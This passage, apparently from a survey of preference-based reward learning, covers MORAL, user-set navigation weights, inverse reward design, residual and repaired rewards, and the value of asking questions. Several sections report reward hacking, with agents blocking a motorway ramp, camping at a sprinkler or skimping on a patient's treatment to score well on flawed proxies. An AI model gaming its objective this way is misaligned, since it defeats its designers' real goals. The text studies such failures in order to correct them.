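The person's choices are modeled with Bradley–Terry, applied to each trajectory's weighted total reward. Suppose trajectory 1 earns 1 for deliveries and 0 for helping people, trajectory 2 earns the reverse, and the only candidate weightings are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). If the person picks trajectory 2, the probability of the second weighting rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Five such answers would raise it to 0.95. If the rewards were ten times larger, a single answer would raise it to 0.998, and one mistaken answer could badly mislead the agent. To prevent this, Peschl and colleagues divide each learned reward by the size of the return that its own imitator earns.

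They also prove a result that links the weights to the KL penalties in the previous section. If the agent gets a bonus for keeping its policy random and the weights on the experts sum to one, maximising the weighted sum amounts to solving

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_P(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,p_i\big)$$

where p_i is the distribution of trajectories that the learned reward attributes to expert i. Each expert serves as a reference policy, and people's answers determine how strongly the agent stays near each one.

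#### The Emergency gridworld

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two small simulated worlds. In Emergency, an agent and six lost people stand on a 6 × 6 grid with a fire extinguisher in one corner. The hand-written reward gives the agent 0.1 for each step it spends at the extinguisher, up to a maximum of 75 steps, and nothing for helping anyone. The researchers learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained to save as many people as possible.

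A program answered the queries, always choosing the trajectory that saved more people and comparing time at the extinguisher only when both saved the same number. After 25 queries, the agent saved 5.76 of the six people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. With ten queries, the agent already found a reasonable trade-off, saving everyone but leaving less time for the fire.

The simulated person in this experiment ranked the baseline objective last, and MORAL adapted to that. A designer would want this if the baseline is only one consideration among several. But the weight on the hand-written reward can fall to zero, so a designer who needs a minimum baseline return would have to add a constraint.

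For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with the method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns one reward from comparisons alone. With 1,000 answers, that agent saved nearly as many people as MORAL (5.62) but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL used 25 answers, but it also had 50 demonstrations and the hand-written reward, so it needed its answers only to set two weights, while the other method had to learn a whole reward function from its answers. The difference in the number of answers therefore doesn't measure how well MORAL asks questions.

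#### The Delivery gridworld

Delivery takes place on a 16 × 16 grid with 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and eight vases. The agent has 50 steps, and the hand-written reward gives +1 per delivery. One set of demonstrations came from an agent that helped people and another from an agent that cleaned tiles, and both agents avoided the vases. The simulated person wanted deliveries, help and cleaning in a given ratio, such as 3:1:1, and chose whichever trajectory came closer to it. The researchers ran the method with 25 queries for every combination of the numbers 1 to 3 in that ratio.

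Most of the resulting policies came close to the requested ratio. Policies with more weight on deliveries broke more vases, because the hand-written baseline reward has no term for vases and only the demonstrations discouraged breaking them.

Another test used a hostile simulated person who always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both demonstrators avoided vases and the weights can't be negative, so no weighting could reward breaking them. The researchers left the delivery reward out of this test. Had they included it, a hostile person could presumably have got more vases broken by pushing the weight towards deliveries. Peschl and colleagues note that the protection holds only if every component reward leads to safe behaviour by itself.

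The MORAL paper also compares queries chosen by the agent with random ones. More queries improved the match to the requested ratio when the agent chose them, but 50 random queries did worse than 25. Replacing 10% of the answers with random ones sharply increased error. Even with 30% random answers, chosen queries did slightly better than random queries with perfect answers. No person answered a query in any of these experiments, and random errors only roughly approximate human ones.

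MORAL is a good reply to Cao and colleagues' objection, but only for learning the weights. It needs so few answers because it relies on the designer and the demonstrators having already supplied every reward that matters. If nobody has demonstrated going round a conversation instead of through it, no choice of weights will reliably produce that behaviour. A reward estimator like Marta and colleagues' could learn it from comparisons, but would probably need more of them.

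### Letting users set the weights

A user can also set a robot's reward weights directly. De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, fix the weight of the core reward at one and let the user adjust the weights of three style objectives: keeping away from the person, arriving quickly, and following a demonstrated path. They vary the style weights during training and give them to the policy as an input, so the trained robot can change its behaviour as soon as the weights change, without retraining.

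The core reward gives 125 for each metre of progress and −1,000 for a collision. Each style objective carries a penalty of 0 to 10 per step, and the style weights sum to one, so the total style penalty is at most 10 per step. At five steps a second, a collision loses the robot as much reward as 20 seconds of the maximum style penalty, plus the reward for the progress it would have gone on to make. The core reward strongly discourages collisions but doesn't forbid them, so it is a heavily weighted term and not a constraint.

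In simulation, the robot reached its goal without a collision in all 3,300 test runs, which covered 33 combinations of style weights. A simpler method that also took the weights as an input succeeded in at most 55% of runs, so the training algorithm mattered a great deal. With all the style weight on distance, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres, compared with 0.64 metres for a robot trained on the core reward alone. The robot kept this distance partly by driving closer to obstacles, which de Heuvel and colleagues describe as accepting a higher risk of collision. A style setting can therefore reduce the safety margin that the core objective provides, even when no collisions are recorded.

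In these experiments, the researchers designed the demonstrated path as a fixed pattern in which the robot approaches the person and circles them. They learned a reward for it by adding increasing amounts of noise to an imitator's actions and ranking the less noisy trajectories higher, so no human had to compare trajectories. The robot followed the pattern less well when the person was walking, because it had trained only with people standing still.

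Few users could say whether they want a distance weight of 0.6 or 0.8. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* avoids this problem by translating ordinary language into weights for a robot of the same kind. A vision-language model describes the scene, and a language model turns the user's comment into a written rule for similar scenes. Another language model converts the relevant rules into four weights, for short routes, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. The researchers call reaching the goal and avoiding collisions "non-negotiable constraints". They train the robot on both and instruct the rule-writing model to reject conflicting rules, but these steps don't guarantee a minimum level of performance on either constraint.

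On 27 test scenes, the best of four language models produced weights with an average error of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst had an error of 0.44. Twenty-four people rated how easy the best model's rules were to interpret, giving them an average of 6.35 out of 7, but these people never saw a robot act on the rules.

The researchers tested the robot's behaviour separately, with five runs per setting. When told to keep its distance, the robot stayed further from people in all three places tested: 1.25 metres instead of 1.01 in an office, 2.01 instead of 1.42 in a home kitchen, and 1.23 instead of 0.94 in a supermarket. When asked to be efficient in the kitchen, it took a shorter path (2.96 metres instead of 3.26), but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, which implies a trip of about 33 seconds instead of 14. A user who asked for efficiency probably wanted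 to save time, but the translation had turned the request into a preference for short routes.

A new instruction takes about 19 seconds to pass through all three models, and the robot keeps moving on its old weights until then. That delay is fine for somebody who lives with the robot but too long for a stranger passing it in a corridor. The system also produces a single set of weights with no posterior, so the robot has no measure of how likely it is to have misunderstood. The researchers do suggest that the robot ask the user when an instruction conflicts with an earlier one, instead of leaving the language model to resolve the conflict.

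## Correcting a baseline reward that is wrong

The methods in the last two sections assume that the baseline objective is right about whatever it covers. When it is sometimes wrong, people's answers can be used to correct what the designer wrote as well as to fill in what the designer left out.

### Reward hacking

An agent is reward hacking when it scores well on a proxy reward while doing badly by the true objective. A standard example is the blocked motorway ramp, where the proxy is high mean speed, which seems much the same as the true objective of short journeys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the motorway and the agent controls one more on the ramp. If that car merges, all 21 travel at 23 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 keep going at 25, and the mean speed is 500 / 21, or about 23.8, so the agent stops. Over one kilometre, merging gives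 every car a journey of about 43 seconds. Stopping cuts 20 of the journeys to 40 seconds, but if the last car waits out a five-minute simulation, the average rises to about 52 seconds.

Requiring a minimum baseline return would make this worse. If the designer required a mean speed of at least 23.5, merging would fail that requirement and blocking the ramp would meet it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied when this happens in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong quantity, such as mean speed, or measured the right quantity over too small an area. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times as large.

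For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and for four of those it fell abruptly. In the traffic task, small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly, and larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. A designer who tests a small agent before training a bigger one may get no warning of the drop. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

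A flawed proxy does not always lead to reward hacking. In one Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving and for shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks scored higher on both rewards, because planes that survived longer passed more checkpoints, which earned points.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, much like an answer to a query. The designer wrote the reward with certain situations in mind, so it is strong evidence about what they want in those situations and weak evidence about what they want in others.

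Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w\* the weights that express the true goal. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The model of the designer is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w\*. To calculate it cheaply, the agent can pretend that it has watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and infer a reward from those.

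In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The training map had no lava, so every possible weight on lava explains the written reward equally well, and the agent's probabilities for that weight don't change. Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance that crossing lava reduces the reward by 10 and a 90% chance that it has no effect, and a short cut across the lava adds 3. The expected gain is 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent plan for the worst weights in a sample from the posterior. If the sample includes the weight that penalises lava, the short cut is worth 3 − 10 = −7 and the robot goes round.

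On small grid maps with 5% lava, this agent entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector. It did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. It would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would help with this problem. Similarly, if the designer of the robot in the hall tested it in an empty building, the lack of a term for crowds is no evidence that people don't mind them, and the robot has a good reason to ask.

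Later work uses different evidence about the intended reward or a different model of the designer's mistakes. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces some errors to users' false beliefs about the agent and uses the likely false beliefs to choose better questions to ask them.

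Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the environment the designer wrote it for. The traffic reward fails in that environment. An agent that applied inverse reward design to this reward would conclude that the designer probably wanted a blocked ramp.

### Residual reward models

If the written reward can be wrong from the start, the agent needs evidence from somewhere else. Cao and colleagues get it from comparisons. Their residual reward model adds a learned correction r′ to the reward available before training, r⁰, which they call the prior reward:

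$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The prior reward stays fixed, and a neural network learns the correction from people's answers. The network also receives the prior reward's value as an input, so it can learn, for example, to subtract from the prior reward wherever that reward is high.

The loss comes from assuming that the true reward is normally distributed around the prior reward, with variance σ², and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The most probable correction then minimises

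$$-\sum_{\text{answers}}\log P(\text{answer}\mid r^0+r')\;+\;\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|r'\|^2$$

The sum rewards agreement with the answers, and the squared term keeps the correction small. In practice, the researchers drop the squared term and use a tanh function to keep the network's output between −1 and +1.

This limit makes the scale of the prior reward important. If the prior reward rates the wrong action 3 higher than the right one, the correction can at most subtract 1 from the wrong action and add 1 to the right one, so the wrong action still leads by 1, however many people object. To avoid this, the method scales down any prior reward that varies much more widely than the correction can.

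#### Three kinds of prior reward

The researchers tried prior rewards from three sources. Some were hand-written rules of thumb, such as a penalty for the distance from a robot's hand to an object and from the object to its goal. GPT-5 wrote others from a description of the task and the simulator's code, and the researchers kept the one that performed best out of five samples. They learned the rest from demonstrations, using the same adversarial method as MORAL.

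The language model's rewards worked best on simulated manipulation and less well on walking. For a two-legged walker, GPT-5 added up terms for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stood still could collect half the maximum reward. The simulator's own reward multiplies posture by speed, so standing still earns much less.

#### Simulated tasks

In four of the eight main tasks, a simulated arm handled objects. Two more were of the same kind but used camera images, and in the other two a robot had to walk. The researchers ran each task with 10 random seeds, and a program answered the queries using the true reward. The main comparison method was PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from the answers to queries. All three kinds of prior reward led to faster learning than PEBBLE.

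The benefit was larger when answers were scarce or unreliable. With only a tenth of the usual answers, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with hand-written and language priors stayed at 85% or more. In a button-pressing task where 10% of the answers were wrong, a different comparison method succeeded 16% of the time. Adding a correction to a prior raised this to 99% with the hand-written prior, 91% with the language prior, and 47% with the imitation prior. When 15% of the answers were wrong, no version reached 50%.

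The agent still pressed the button reliably when the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written prior, because the correction network had learned to correct the sign. On a door-unlocking task, however, learning was slower with a reversed prior than with no prior.

#### People and a real arm

Five volunteers also answered queries for a window-opening task. With only 400 queries in total, the residual model again learned faster than PEBBLE. The interface showed each clip's total reward to help with close calls, so this was an easier test than one where people rely only on their own judgement.

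For the tests on a physical arm, the researchers trained policies in simulation with computer-generated answers and transferred them to the arm without further training. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 attempts on the arm, 20 for each of five seeds.

| Task | Simulation steps | PEBBLE | Residual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33% | 45% |
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
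| Push a cube | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push a cube | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up and move a cube | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up and move a cube | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

On the two easier tasks, the prior reward mostly saved training time, and the differences in final performance could be due to chance. On the hardest task, the robot learned only with the prior reward. That prior rewarded only moving the hand towards the cube, which is part of the task but not all of it.

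### Preference-Based Reward Repair

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method designed for rewards that encourage the wrong behavior, such as one that leads an agent to block a ramp. Like a residual model, it adds a learned correction, g, to the written reward, but it has people compare different pairs and learns from their answers in a different way.

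In each round, the agent trains a policy on the reward as repaired so far. People then compare trajectories from that policy with trajectories from a reference policy, which can perform poorly. Earlier methods penalized the agent for deviating from a reference policy, but here the reference policy is used only for comparison.

The algorithm sorts the answers into a set D⁺, where the original proxy ranks the pair as the person did, and a set D⁻, where it doesn't. The correction minimises

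$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

The term L_pref is the standard Bradley–Terry loss for the repaired reward. The λ₁ term penalizes changes to the proxy reward where it already ranks a pair of trajectories as the person does. Where the two rankings differ, the λ₂ term penalizes changes to the reward of the trajectory the person preferred, so the correction that adds least to the loss is to lower the reward of the rejected trajectory. Both weights shrink as more preferences are collected, so the data can eventually outweigh both penalties.

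The four routes in the hall show why lowering the reward of a rejected route is better than raising the reward of the preferred one. The baseline ranks the crowd (10) above its edge (9) and the detour (8), and the wary user ranks these three in the reverse order. The reference policy in this example is the detour. The robot starts with the route through the crowd, and the user prefers the detour, so the algorithm lowers the crowd route's reward to below 8. The edge route, still at 9, now has the highest reward, and the user rejects it too. After two answers the robot takes the detour. Had the algorithm raised the detour's reward to 11 after the first answer, the robot would have copied the reference policy at once and never tried anything else. Copying the reference policy does no harm here, but it would if that policy were poor.

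The method can also get stuck. If the reference policy is the edge route, one answer from the user moves the robot from the crowd to the edge. After that, the method compares the edge route with itself, so the user never sees the detour, which is worth twice as much.

#### Tests on four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations with three random seeds each. Simulated people answered according to the true return, with errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model.

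| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the agent learns to do | Answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards mean speed | Block the ramp | 361 |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict rules when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Counts money, not health | Save on treatment at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
| Tomato gridworld | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stay at the sprinkler | 361 |

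Pan and colleagues had done the reverse in the glucose task, using health risk as the proxy reward and cost as the true reward. Whether a reward is wrong depends on whose objective is the true one.

The comparison methods included learning a reward from scratch, residual reward models, and training on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The researchers chose the form and strength of that penalty using the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. Reward repair still matched or beat every comparison method on all four tasks. After two rounds it was clearly ahead on three, and in traffic it tied with learning from scratch. Its results were also steadier from round to round on every task except glucose. This steadiness matters because a designer who can't observe the true reward doesn't know which round to stop at.

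Both new parts of the method contributed. Replacing the three-term loss with the ordinary one made performance lower and less stable on every task. Residual models with the three-term loss still needed more answers than reward repair, except in the traffic task. Removing only one of the two extra terms hurt performance in the pandemic and glucose tasks but made little difference in the others. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual ones, which suggests that behaving differently from the agent matters more for a reference policy than performing well.

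These are large numbers of answers for a method meant to reduce how many people have to give. Christiano and colleagues found that people took three to five seconds to respond when the clips lasted a second or two. At that rate, one round of the pandemic task would take a person between five and nine hours. It would probably take longer, because each item is a 192-day course of a pandemic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated answers because collecting so many from experts would cost too much.

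#### What the theorems guarantee

Let π_t be the best policy for the repaired reward in round t, and J_r the true expected return. Theorem 4.3 states that

$$\pi_t=\pi_{t-1}\;\Longrightarrow\;J_r(\pi_t)\ge J_r(\pi_{\rm ref})$$

The theorem guarantees that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. It assumes that people answer without error and prefer the trajectory with less regret, which is the total amount by which a trajectory's actions fall short of the best available ones. It also requires the repaired reward to agree with every answer and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to shrink to zero. The proof in the appendix is for infinite data and infinitely many rounds. As currently stated, the theorem needs only finite sets of trajectories, but they must include every trajectory that either policy could produce, and people must compare every pair.

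Under the repaired reward, the best policy's trajectories have no regret, so none of them ranks below a reference trajectory. The repaired reward is consistent with people's answers, so the same ranking holds for true regret. A policy's average regret is the gap between its return and the best achievable return, so a policy with less average regret has a higher return. This argument requires the policy to have stopped changing, because people have not compared its trajectories until then.

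The experiments don't meet these conditions. The simulated people made errors and judged by return, and a few dozen trajectories can't cover everything that might happen in a continuous simulation. The guarantee is also only as good as the reference policy. In the hall, with the edge route as the reference, the wary user is guaranteed a total of 4.

Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 cover a version that sometimes compares other policies that the agent is more uncertain about. If return is a linear function of known features and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the total loss from using imperfect policies over T rounds grows roughly as √T. A hundred times as many rounds would cut the average loss per round to about a tenth. The researchers turned off this extra exploration in their experiments because it is intractable on such large tasks, so the theorems don't cover the tested version.

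A repaired reward is still a proxy. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards, the policies again performed close to the best achievable level in the traffic, glucose control and pandemic tasks. Longer training improved the pandemic policy, but performance in the glucose task eventually declined. The researchers advise training a new policy for only as long as the policies used during the repair, because people's answers covered only the behaviour those policies produced.

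### Why residual models did well in one set of tests and badly in another

Residual models learned quickly in Cao and colleagues' tests, but in the tomato gridworld they still performed badly after people had answered many comparisons. The difference comes mostly from what people compared. With a residual model, the pairs come from the agent's own recent behaviour. In the gridworld, the agent headed straight for the sprinkler and passed at most three tomatoes on the way. People preferred trajectories that watered more of these tomatoes, so the model raised the reward for visiting them. This gave the agent even more reason to stay in that part of the grid, and people never saw it visit the tomatoes elsewhere.

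On the robot arm, a hand moving towards a cube will sometimes touch or push it, so the agent's own behaviour included steps towards the real goal. The reversed prior is harder to explain this way because it pushed the agent away from the button. But it was wrong in the same way everywhere, so the network could learn to reverse it from almost any pair of clips. The sprinkler reward treats the tomatoes correctly and is wrong about only one square, so only a comparison with an agent that ignores the sprinkler reveals the error.

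The two sets of tests differed in other ways. Cao and colleagues' simulated teacher compared segments of 50 steps, while the gridworld comparisons covered whole episodes of 100 steps, making it harder to tell which step led to the preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the policies with a different algorithm. They did not try reward repair on the robot-arm tasks, so its advantage may not extend to prior rewards that are merely incomplete.

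### When to constrain and when to correct

A baseline can be right even if a user dislikes its best policy. The wary user dislikes the route through the crowd, but it is the fastest safe route, and the baseline was only meant to measure speed and safety. The agent corrects a wrong baseline the same way it accounts for a user's preferences, by adding a learned term to the baseline reward. The practical difference is whether the designer still requires a minimum baseline return.

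That is reasonable when people want what the baseline measures. Fewer collisions are good in themselves, so a limit on collisions remains sensible however capable the agent becomes. Mean speed matters only as a sign of short journeys, and a capable agent can raise it while making journeys longer, so a reward of that kind needs correcting. The designer can check for such a flaw by training a full-size agent on the baseline alone for the full training time, since smaller agents may not find it. If the agent does the task in a way that some people find unpleasant, the baseline can stay and the robot can learn their preferences. If the agent avoids the task, as the car on the ramp did, the reward itself has to change.

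Many baselines contain both kinds of term. A designer could keep the collision limit as a separate constraint and let people's answers correct the rest. Collisions are rare, so few of the compared clips would contain one, and a learned correction could weaken the collision penalty without anybody noticing. The designer should also correct the reward before choosing the slack, because a slack of 2 means little while the reward that defines it is still changing.

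## What an answer is worth

Suppose the designer has settled the baseline objective and allows a slack of 2. The robot in the hall may then go through the crowd (A), along its edge (B) or round by the detour (C), and it still gives equal probabilities to an easy-going and a wary user. Route A has an expected total of (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, B has 6.5 and C has 8, so without asking the robot takes the detour. If it knew the user's type, it would take A for an easy-going user, for a total of 10, and C for a wary one, for a total of 8, which average 9. A perfect answer therefore raises the expected return from 8 to 9, and the robot should give up no more than 1 to get it.

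### The definition

This difference is the expected value of information (EVOI). Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, define it for a system that recommends products, and the same definition works for an agent choosing a policy. Let U(π, θ) be the total return of policy π if the user's preferences are θ, let Π be the set of policies that the slack allows, and let o stand for an answer to question q. Then

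$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid q)\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb E\big[U(\pi,\theta)\mid o\big]\;-\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb E\big[U(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the best expected return after an answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the best expected return now. The first maximum is inside the sum because the agent picks its policy after it hears the answer. EVOI is in the same units as return, so the agent can compare it directly with the query cost, which is not in the formula, and ask only when EVOI is higher.

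In the hall, asking helps only easy-going users, who gain 2 half the time. A wary user gets the detour whether or not the robot asks.

### From medical decisions to robots

The expected value of information (EVOI) comes from decision analysis, where Howard set it out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used it to choose questions about people's preferences in prenatal testing. Two tests could detect chromosomal conditions such as Down's syndrome, but both carried a risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about each possible outcome. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one, so the program started with a probability distribution based on other women's preferences and repeatedly asked the question with the highest EVOI.

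The researchers tested the program on preferences that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. At the looser of two stopping thresholds, it needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. Its recommendations were close to the best ones for most of the women, falling short by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a few women got much worse recommendations, with a largest shortfall of 0.28.

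*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) assigns a penalty to each question and treats the whole interview as one planning problem. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) studies questions that ask a person to pick a favourite from several options. It proves that, if people choose without error, the best set of options to ask about is also the best shortlist to offer. In the hall example, a user who may choose between A and C will get 10 if easy-going and 8 if wary. The average is 9, which is also what the robot expects after a perfect answer.

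*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) applied EVOI to agents that ask a human operator for help. The agent describes a situation, asks which action the operator would take, and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the operator's rewards. If only the rewards are uncertain, the policy with the highest expected return is the best policy for the average reward function, but the agent still has to find a new best policy for every possible reply to every question it considers. Evaluating a question this way took about 200 times as long as a method that looked only at uncertainty.

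### Noisy answers

Now suppose the user's answer is right 80% of the time. If the answer is "easy-going", the probability that the user is easy-going rises to 0.8, and route A has an expected total of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which beats the detour's 8. If the answer is "wary", the detour remains best. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 8.2 and the answer is worth 0.2. If the robot can ask only once, asking is worthwhile if it reduces the total by 0.15, but not if it reduces it by 0.25.

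An answer's value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If the answer is right with probability p, its value is 4p − 3 when p is above 0.75 and zero otherwise. When p is 0.75 or below, the risk of taking a wary user through the crowd is too great even if the answer is "easy-going".

Some mistakes are also worse than others. Mistaking an easy-going user for a wary one loses the user 2, while the reverse mistake loses 6. Suppose the robot asks the user to choose between A and C, and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. An easy-going user prefers A by 2 and picks it 88% of the time, while a wary user prefers C by 6 and picks it 99.8% of the time. This question is worth 0.87. If the average accuracy were still 94% but the errors were spread evenly between the two kinds of user, it would be worth only 0.76. If people also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues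 assumed, the question's value falls from 0.87 to 0.69.

### Why EVOI cannot be negative

A free answer cannot lower the expected return of an agent that has correct probabilities and may ignore what it hears. Let π₀ be the best policy before the question. After any answer, the agent can still follow π₀, so its best policy must do at least as well:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb E\big[U(\pi,\theta)\mid o\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[U(\pi_0,\theta)\mid o\big]$$

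Averaging both sides over the possible answers gives

$$\sum_o P(o\mid q)\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb E\big[U(\pi,\theta)\mid o\big]\;\ge\;\sum_o P(o\mid q)\,\mathbb E\big[U(\pi_0,\theta)\mid o\big]=\mathbb E\big[U(\pi_0,\theta)\big]$$

The last step holds because the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the agent's original probabilities. The right-hand side is the best expected return without asking, so EVOI is at least zero. It equals zero exactly when π₀ is still a best policy after every possible answer.

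An individual answer can still lower the robot's expected total. Suppose the robot gives a 90% probability that its user is easy-going. It plans to take route A, with an expected total of 9.2. If a perfect answer reveals a wary user, the robot switches to the detour and expects only 8. Its expected total has fallen by 1.2, but the switch gains 6, because A would have given this user only 2. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues) defines the gain from an answer by comparing the old and new policies under the new beliefs, so it is never negative. Averaged over the possible answers, the change in expected total is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the gain from switching is also 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

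### When asking does harm

Cohn and colleagues checked their predictions on small simulated problems drawn from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. For one type of question, the agent predicted an average gain of 0.0212 and the actual gain was 0.0202. Such a close match isn't guaranteed for a robot in a real hall, and the proof fails if the robot's probabilities are wrong.

The response model may be wrong. If the robot assumes that answers are right 80% of the time, it will take A whenever the answer is "easy-going". If they are right only 60% of the time, this lowers its average return by 0.6, not counting any penalty for asking. A robot that has to obey every answer can also do worse by asking, even if its probabilities are correct. With answers that are right 70% of the time, it loses 0.2 on average, whereas a robot free to ignore them would take the detour and lose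 nothing.

A wrong prior can do as much damage. Suppose 90% of the people in the hall are wary, but the robot gives each kind of person a probability of 0.5. With answers that are right 80% of the time, it sends too many wary users through the crowd and loses 0.92 on average. A perfect answer would have prevented this because the robot would not have needed its prior. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that good priors are often hard to obtain or unavailable, and they also study a method that needs no prior. It scores a policy by its worst possible shortfall from the best policy for that user. In the hall, this shortfall is 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, and a perfect answer reduces the lowest shortfall from 2 to zero. The method works poorly with noisy answers because it treats every answer as certain.

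The proof also assumes the person's preferences are fixed, as Boutilier does. Viappiani and Boutilier note that people often construct preferences while making a decision, and Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that the order of questions affects the answers. Asking someone whether crowds bother them may make them start to notice the crowd. Suppose 90% of users are easy-going, but the question makes half of them wary before they reply. Even if everyone then answers truthfully, the average return is 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 8 = 8.9, less than the 9.2 from taking route A without asking.

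Averaging over different people's preferences is also difficult because their returns have to be on a common scale. If the designer doubled all the returns of easy-going users, no user would rank the routes differently, but the value of a perfect answer would rise from 1 to 2. Boutilier acknowledges that such averages need extra assumptions and suggests that a sceptical reader treat the returns as money.

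### Information that changes no decision

An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worth nothing. Suppose the robot also doesn't know how its user feels about waiting (route D), and the total return for waiting is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7. An exact answer would remove three bits of uncertainty. But waiting is always worth less than the detour, which is worth 8 to both kinds of user, so the answer cannot change the robot's choice and its EVOI is zero. Learning whether the user is easy-going or wary removes only one bit but has an EVOI of 1.

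*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses information gain to choose questions. An agent that did the same would ask about waiting first.

### Questions that are worth more together

All of these values are myopic because they assume that the agent asks one question and then acts. This can make a useful series of questions look worthless. Suppose the robot can ask whether its user avoids busy shops and whether they dislike packed trains. Each answer correctly indicates whether the user is easy-going or wary 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. After one answer of "easy-going", route A has an expected total of 7.6, so the robot still takes the detour and the answer is worth nothing. After two such answers, the probability of an easy-going user is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and A is worth 8.76, which is 0.76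 more than the detour. The robot will hear two such answers 29% of the time, so the pair of questions is worth 0.29 × 0.76, or 0.22.

| Accuracy of each answer | Value of one answer | Value of two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two answers are worth more than twice as much as one at 80%, but less than twice as much at 90%, where the first answer already resolves most of the uncertainty.

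This changes the earlier conclusion about a penalty of 0.25 per question. One answer with 80% accuracy is worth only 0.2, so a myopic robot would not ask. But a robot that plans ahead can ask the first question and continue only if the answer is "easy-going", since after "wary" it will take the detour whatever the second answer is. It asks 1.5 questions on average, so its average penalty is 0.375, which is less than the 0.52 the information is worth.

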